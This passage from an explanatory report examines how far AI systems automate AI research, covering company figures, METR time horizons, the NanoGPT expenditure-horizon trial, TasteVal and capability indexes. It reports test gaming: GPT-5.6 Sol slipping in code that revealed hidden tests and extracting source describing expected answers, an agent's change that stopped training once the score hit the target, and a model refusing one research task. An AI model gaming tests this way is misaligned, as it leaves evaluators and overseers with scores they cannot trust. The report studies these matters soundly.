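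The list will go out of date over time. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarizes results, which AI systems may not need if they can share information in other ways. If AI made such a task unnecessary, it would either drop off the list or stay on it as a task that AI hadn't taken over.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable figures. The nearest is from Google's parent company, Alphabet, which said on its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025 that AI generates 50% of new code at Google (cited by Chan and colleagues). This figure covers all of Google, including products that have little to do with AI research. It is also older than the OpenAI and Anthropic figures, so it doesn't show that Google is behind.

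Google DeepMind has given examples instead. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design that Google built into the next generation of its AI chips. This is a real contribution to AI research, but one success can't show what share of the work AI does.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues argued in March 2026 that no single measure tracks automation well and proposed 14 to use together. Five come from experiments, such as comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Two come from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from company accounts and policies. Several deal with whether people can still oversee the research, for example by counting defects in AI's output or attempts by AI systems to sabotage the research.

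The metrics most relevant to AI's share of the work avoid counting its output. One is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If AI replaces labor, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute should rise. It also rises when a company does a larger training run, so Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how the company divides its compute. A shift toward running agents internally is better evidence of automation, especially if the compute used for those agents grows faster than the compute used to serve customers, since a growing company uses more of both.

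Another metric is how researchers spend their time. Software, possibly with AI reading the screen, would record how many hours they spend writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents and checking the agents' work. A large shift from doing research to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss ideas that come to people outside the office, and staff may object to the monitoring.

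Chan and colleagues also propose a survey each time a company makes a major decision, such as starting a large training run. The questions would cover whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people accepted with little change. The survey would capture the planning work that token counts miss. They consider the answers highly sensitive and suggest that companies could share such data confidentially with governments or auditors.

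Some metrics, such as the number of researchers, can move in the wrong direction as AI's share of the work rises rapidly. Automation should eventually reduce headcount, but while people are still needed for some steps, AI makes each of them more valuable, so a company may hire more.

OpenAI's November update partly addresses this, with sections on agent use relative to the cost of human labor and on where researchers spend their time. This information would be especially useful if other companies reported it in the same way.

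### Why a large share can go with a small speedup

Suppose three teams each had 100 tasks before AI, and AI now does 90% of each team's tasks. For simplicity, assume AI's work takes none of the staff's time.

| Team | What changed | AI's share of tasks | Speedup of the original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI took over 90 of 100 equally long tasks | 90% | 10× |
| B | AI took over the 90 shortest tasks, which used to take 30% of the time | 90% | 1.4× |
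| C | AI does 900 new tasks, while people still do the original 100 | 90% | 1× |

Two teams can use AI for the same share of their tasks but save different amounts of time. Estimating the speedup requires knowing what fraction of their old working hours people no longer have to spend, which in turn requires a record of how they spent their time before AI. Companies that didn't keep such a record have to rely on what staff remember.

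At real companies, AI does some work that people probably wouldn't have been assigned to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Measured in human time, Claude therefore did the work of about 48 engineers that month. But Anthropic had not assigned an engineer to spend four years on these fixes, presumably because they weren't worth that much time. The fixes were useful, but crediting AI with four years of work would greatly overstate what the company gained.

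Team B illustrates the other problem: the work left to people may limit how fast research goes. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as agents produced more code. Claude now reviews every proposed change as well, and in a test on past data, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's chatbot website. This may ease the bottleneck, but people still have to catch the remaining bugs. Anthropic's staff also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them takes more effort than before.

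OpenAI also expects that as agents take over more tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. AI's measured share could then keep rising for months while the speedup barely changes.

When AI already does nearly all the work, a small increase in its share can allow a much larger speedup. By Amdahl's law, raising AI's share of the original hours from 98% to 99% doubles the maximum speedup, from 50 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck could dramatically speed up AI progress while changing the metrics only slightly.

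The shares are still useful despite these objections. Agents can hardly speed up research much if researchers rarely use them, so the low shares in early 2025 were good evidence against a large speedup at that time. The shares for late 2026 are high enough to remove that reason for doubt, but they are compatible with either a large or a modest speedup.

### Reasons to overstate or understate

The companies sell the agents whose work they measure, so high numbers are good advertising. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its code figures while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. High numbers also support both companies' policy positions. Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause when it published its figures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI released its September report on the same weekend that its chief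 scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

Other incentives lower the reported figures. Chan and colleagues point out that a company may understate automation if it fears government intervention, and that researchers may play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Companies also have a competitive reason to withhold details altogether. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

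In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic probably had stronger incentives to overstate the share than to understate it, since a high share helped them with customers and investors and carried no automatic legal penalty. But both companies published facts that made their agents look worse. OpenAI reported a 25% success rate on serving code and a frequent need for human help, and Anthropic warned that its code figures exaggerate productivity. The companies seem unlikely to have invented figures. Selective reporting is a more realistic concern, since a company with several accurate shares can choose which one to emphasize.

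If a high share brought new restrictions, a company would gain an incentive to report a lower one. It could move many tasks from "leads" to "collaborates" by having an engineer approve one more step, or by giving its AI grader slightly stricter instructions. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations check measures like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could catch a change in the grader's instructions by having each new version of the grader rescore the same set of old tasks.

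## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Anyone with access to a model can give it a research problem and see how far it gets, without relying on a company's records. The tester fixes the task, the budget and the scoring, so the results are easier to interpret than counts of tokens used or code merged. But the results show only what an agent can do alone under those conditions, not how much it speeds up a company's research.

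### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known tests of this kind come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating an AI system by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

METR starts with a set of tasks, most of them in software, and times skilled people on them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

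chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours, which matters to a company that can't check every result. All these times are how long the tasks take a person. The agent itself may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person all day.

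The curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the doubling time can stay steady even when the rate at which AI is improving changes.

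The human times are uncertain too, because METR has only a few attempts at some tasks and sometimes has to guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Accounting for people who tried and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which has not been tested.

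### Results in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less, had become nearly too easy for models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon in January was about five hours, and that she expected it to reach about 24 by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR could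 no longer determine its limit from its failures.

Longer tasks fix this problem but are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two people do each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human completion times in METR's new task set are estimates. A horizon of 27 hours therefore depends partly on how long METR thinks people would take.

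Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model slipped code that revealed hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

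Testing work that has no checkable answer is the problem with the least obvious solution. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving.

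Other tests on real work had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on internal tasks.

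### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon counts only success or failure, and it sets no limit on what the agent may spend. In July 2026, METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Choose a problem that people have already worked hard on, and a starting solution.
2. Estimate how much human labor each further improvement costs.
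3. Run an agent from the same starting solution and record its improvement at each level of spending, including its tokens and the chips for its experiments.
4. Find the budget at which people and the agent would have made equal progress.

The agent is more cost-effective than people only below that budget. Agents tend to lead at first and fall behind once they run out of easy improvements, as in the apple-picking model.

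Suppose a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor and a 1.1% improvement costs $2,750. An agent achieves 1% for $500 but then slows down and reaches 1.1% only after $2,750. Its expenditure horizon is therefore $2,750. A sensible company would stop the agent long before then, because stopping at $500 saves $2,000 compared with human labor, while stopping at the horizon saves nothing. If an agent never fell behind people, it would have no expenditure horizon, and the company would have no reason to prefer people for that problem at any budget.

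### The NanoGPT trial

METR applied the method to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two people who had set 25 of the 82 records. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six of these, which together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind the other records, and raised its estimates because they were too low for those six. The final figure was about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This excludes the outside research that some records drew on, as well as general thinking and conversation about the contest, which one of the two put at about 500 hours over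 a year.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each and about five days, starting from a March 2026 record of 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 seemed to make progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR timed them again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast only by chance. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If each timing had a random error of 0.3% (one standard deviation), the best of 650 changes that had no effect would look about 0.9% faster.

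The four newer models made real gains and had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, comparable to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer reviewed their changes and particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how data gets to the chips, but rejected others as brittle, including one by Opus 4.8 that ended training as soon as the score reached the target. Only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes the maintainer would accept.

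The dollar figures are very sensitive to the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The missing hours of thinking suggest that the true price is above $2,500, which would make the horizons longer. The agents' gains would still be only 1% to 1.5%. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone had contributed little by comparison. METR's setup probably wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much, because the agents had nearly stopped finding improvements.

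The trial did not include the models that companies were using by the autumn. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a constrained version of the speedrun, one of five tasks in a pre-release review. METR does not appear to have published an expenditure horizon for that model.

### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested newer models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on a different research skill: deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Researchers call this skill "taste". It matters because a company that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them and so gets more out of its chips.

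TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. This keeps differences in coding skill out of the comparison. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

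Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. They paid the experts to read about the topic for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same coding agent and the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

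The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the experiment compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert reached a final score after 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone gives almost the same figure. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

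The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Most of the recent improvement has therefore been in reaching good solutions sooner. Models have also improved slowly at predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. They are about halfway from a naive guess to the best possible accuracy, and on the current trend would be 90% of the way there in late 2030.

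Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model check 540 of the models' submissions for originality. The better ones mostly combined published methods, and none contained a newly invented component. The experts didn't invent anything either, so TasteVal can't show whether people are better at inventing. The best experts handled random variation more carefully. They measured how much the results of identical runs differed and ignored any single improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

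### From test scores to faster research

If Opus 5.5's advantage carried over fully to an AI company, the company would get 2.3 times as much from its experiment compute. Using Redwood Research's constants, its algorithms would then improve about 1.45 times as fast and its AI overall about 1.3 times as fast, not counting any labor saved. Given the confidence interval alone, the overall figure could be anywhere from 1.04 to 1.6. This calculation assumes that AI chooses all the experiments and that the company's own researchers are no better at choosing them than the recruited experts.

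Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar extrapolation, which they call naive, to see whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. On TasteVal, better taste has recently added about 15% to effective experiment compute for each ECI point. That would be enough to sustain acceleration over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible if AI ran all research, but not if people still accounted for a third of research spending and experiments for more than about 30%. The answer depends on how far companies have automated the rest of their research, which TasteVal doesn't measure.

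The advantage might also shrink outside the test. Every TasteVal task has a quick and reliable score, while researchers at AI companies must often devise their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had seen their scores. The similar drops don't suggest that models are improving more slowly on messy problems, but two models are too few to settle that.

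TasteVal also supplies the problem, whereas researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. Anthropic tests part of this skill with a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model picks the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would score 77%. The researchers at first agreed with one another hardly more often than they would by chance, and Anthropic had to have them discuss their scores and drop the less confident ones to get a usable answer key. A higher score on such a test shows more agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

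TasteVal also differs in scale from research at AI companies. It runs one experiment at a time on one chip, and a NanoGPT run takes under two minutes. AI companies run many experiments at once, and some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Small experiments can still matter. People working on the speedrun invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's numbers during training that many developers now use.

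A model can also do well because the problem was in its training data. The speedrun's records are public, and METR found that some agents it started from an older record already had information about later improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train models on the speedrun. Earlier AI contributions bias results downward by leaving fewer easy improvements for the next agent to find. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid contamination by keeping their tasks secret, but this prevents other researchers from checking whether the tasks resemble real AI research.

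Perhaps the largest omission is that companies can use people and agents together. The NanoGPT contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and they could usually carry out a good idea quickly. A contributor whose agents tested ten doubtful ideas overnight might make much faster progress, even if the same agents could gain only 1% on their own. People can also do worse with AI than without it, as in METR's first developer trial. METR suggests giving people the same optimization problem with and without AI and comparing their progress per dollar, but expects this experiment to be hard to organize.

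## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

If AI makes research faster, better models should arrive sooner than they used to. Outsiders can check this, because anyone can run benchmarks on released models. But the pace also depends on new chips, new staff and new training methods.

### How a capability index works

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale, and the ECI uses their method. It assumes that

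score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50% and one at 160 scores 88%. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

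The formula contains no dates and no training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A single score doesn't show which kinds of tasks a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

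### Looking for a bend

Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new high score between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted their scores with two straight lines that meet at one date. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

This result is imprecise because it rests on only 17 data points. The 90% confidence interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. A single straight line did better in 10% to 20% of random resamples of the data, depending on the criterion. Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method gives a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024.

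Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each curve to early data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. For these three, the best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

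The fourth metric, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration.

In newer data, Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. It rose at just under 15 points a year from then until GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The public index's growth rate therefore changed once, in 2024, and did not change again in the months when companies were handing much more of their research to agents.

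### Start dates, models and scales

The rate of progress nearly doubles on a chart that starts in 2022, but a chart that starts in September 2024 shows no acceleration. The estimated date of the acceleration also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. Epoch AI's first method did not allow for a sudden jump in scores. If reasoning models caused such a jump, the steeper line had to start early to reach their scores, which may be why the method dated the acceleration to five months before the first reasoning model.

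The measured trend also depends on which models are included. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, which put the company at the frontier and made its trend look like the whole industry's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. That later change is visible in the public ECI, without Anthropic's own index, which METR used to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration.

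The size of Anthropic's speedup can depend heavily on a single model. The company's top score from Epoch AI rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 came out in June 2026. If the second period ends 12 days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the second rate falls to about 16 points a year.

Another problem with time horizons is that doublings don't all represent the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. The longest horizon in Epoch AI's data grew from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, then to nearly 5 hours by November 2025. The horizon doubled about twice as fast in the second period as in the first. The speedup was probably greater when measured by difficulty for AI, because nearly all of the first period's growth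 was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is another measure of progress, and it doesn't rely on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that later training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

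*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a two-part line to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%. In a year, that probability would rise to 51% at the earlier rate and 58% at the later one.

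The ratio is so large partly because loss had hardly changed before. If it had been falling by 0.04 a year, the same drop in 2026 would have been only about four times as fast as the earlier trend. Depending on how METR fits that trend, the ratio ranges from about 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

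The test data come from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code in a similar style could get better at predicting it without improving as much elsewhere. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the dataset is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer and so harder to predict, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and inflated the ratio, but it could not have caused the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which the post calls possible but unlikely.

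Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, companies train models with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts at problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on RL. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their ECI score rose from 126 to 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

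The trends in the two measures therefore changed in different years. The trend in capability scores changed in 2024, when loss was nearly flat, and the trend in loss changed in 2026, when capability scores kept to their existing trend. In a December note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while solving problems. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing loss. This could reconcile the two measures if OpenAI gained more from that skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterward, but METR presents it only as a hypothesis.

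A drop in loss can also come from a larger training run without any new ideas. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that a larger run and a backlog of human research explain most of OpenAI's bend. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, AI assistance may have had little to do with the timing. Spreading the drop between February and November 2026 over those months and the two years before them gives about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate.

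Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss had kept falling in earlier years. METR warns against comparing the two companies' curves directly because they are based on different test data.

### Public records of discoveries

If AI were speeding up research generally, progress on problems that people work on in public should speed up too. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), METR looked for a change of pace around January 2026 and found a sharp acceleration in computer security. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, at least 15 of them credited to AI or AI security firms. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found the change hard to quantify.

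In optimization, which is closer to AI research, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records. The records include the speed of training small models, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program that solves planning problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and a language model is credited in only one change to it, a 0.6% speedup.

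Three of the seven records are weak evidence about 2026. Gurobi publishes one release a year, and the latest in the data is from 2025. The best known bound on the steps needed to multiply large matrices last improved in 2024, and a prize for compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia has had no new winner since October 2023. METR was still surprised that the other records didn't speed up, because in January 2026 a group of researchers had used a simple model and very little money to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried.

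The NanoGPT speedrun has the most detailed history. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 over 77 records, a 31-fold speedup. METR classified these records that April. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas sped it up by a further factor of 3, and ideas invented in the contest by a further factor of 1.6. The first 20 records came mostly from catching up with known research. A third of the later ones contained an invention, but progress was faster early on because using existing ideas is easier than inventing new ones.

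Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, but many recent human records weren't deep either, and four are too few for a comparison. One agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been steady since September 2025. METR thinks the change could be partly due to people using AI without saying so. Agents working alone have made only small further gains.

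| Measure | When the pace changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | April 2024 | 8.3 to 15.5 points a year |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster |
| WeirdML index | No change found | None |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast |
| Seven public optimization records | No clear change by August 2026 | None |

### Why public and company evidence could differ

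METR considers it quite plausible that companies are making algorithmic discoveries faster and keeping them secret. The gains companies have disclosed are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one operation in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a process that led to improvements making token generation over 15% more efficient.

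Outsiders may also have weaker tools. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models. Most contestants presumably also have far less to spend on agents than an AI company does. This could matter, because METR suspects that the rise in reported vulnerabilities is partly due to heavy spending on finding them.

The public records also exclude the effect of extra compute, because the speedrun, Gurobi and Stockfish all measure progress on fixed hardware. New models from AI companies can improve simply because they use more chips. If extra compute were the main cause of faster AI progress, the indexes would show a speedup and these records would not. Secret discoveries would produce the same pattern, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

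A company could separate the two by running its training methods from past years on the same number of chips. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did this with public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale tested, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The scales and benchmarks were both small, so the split may differ at an AI company. Such an experiment also would not show whether people or AI had found the improvements.

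### Other explanations for faster progress

Attribution is even harder for the indexes, because they combine every cause of progress, most obviously growth in compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an annual rate, this is about 90 times as much, though some of the money pays for serving customers. Compute growing at a constant rate would help explain a straight line in the indexes. It could explain a bend only if it had started growing faster, or if companies had found a use for it that improves models more.

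Reinforcement learning (RL) is a likely candidate for such a use. The commenter Popst argues that companies are rapidly scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which would produce a temporary acceleration. nostalgebraist argues that if AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the one in 2024, the industry's frontier should by now be moving four times as fast as it originally did. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, and Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from RL arriving later.

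This explanation fits the timing of the public scores better than AI assistance does, but it is incomplete. Anthropic released a model with extended reasoning in February 2025, so the gain would have had to come from a much larger use of RL later that year. The faster pace has also lasted nearly two years across the industry, which is long for a one-time gain. Progress could stay this fast as long as companies can keep increasing their spending on RL, and then slow down even if AI assistance keeps improving.

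Better benchmark scores may also exaggerate general progress. The three metrics that sped up in Epoch AI's study consist largely of programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted and where software can check answers. Progress on WeirdML, which companies have not focused on, did not speed up. Two indexes that both rely heavily on programming and mathematics could therefore show an acceleration even if progress in other areas had not sped up. Targeting explains the fall in OpenAI's loss less well, since pretraining does not optimize a model for benchmark scores.

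Models may score better because they use more compute on each task, which would be a different kind of progress. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this probably doesn't explain most of the recent gains. One test is whether the cost of running a model on a task is doubling faster than the model's time horizon.

Hiring probably explains less of the bend. Anthropic and OpenAI were already growing fast before 2024, so hiring, like compute, could explain a bend only if it sped up or if earlier hires took time to become productive.

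Companies also learn from one another. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had their own by the end of February 2025. A company that adopts a rival's idea can improve much faster for a while, as the early NanoGPT contestants did, even if the field as a whole isn't making discoveries any faster. This explanation is more plausible for Anthropic's bend than for the industry's, because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI when its bend occurred.

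The 2024 acceleration is the best evidence that AI progress can nearly double in speed without much help from AI. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Popst estimates that AI began to give researchers useful help around the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, in the fall of 2025, at least 18 months after the index began to rise faster. AI assistance could be the cause of a later doubling at one company, but the size of the speedup alone can't show that.

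### Why results lag behind research

Faster research affects a capability index only after a company has trained, tested and released a model that uses the resulting ideas. The largest training runs alone take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in gw. Researchers then need several more models to tell a change in the index's slope from one unusually good release.

Suppose AI assistance made overall progress 1.4 times as fast from January 2026, which is roughly what Kwa's estimate of labor uplift implies for Anthropic. If ideas take six months to reach a released model, the index would keep rising at its old rate of 14 points a year until July, then at about 20 points a year. By the end of the year, the best model would be about 3 points above the old trend. The 90% interval around Fable 5's score is also about plus or minus 3 points, so one model's score would not be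 enough to detect the change even after a year.

A larger and earlier speedup would be easier to detect. If the whole industry's pace had doubled in mid-2025, the best public model would have scored about 6 points above the old trend by June 2026, and Epoch AI's scores show no such gain. The scores don't rule out a smaller speedup, a more recent one, or one that had so far reached only unreleased models.

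## METR's investigation inside Anthropic

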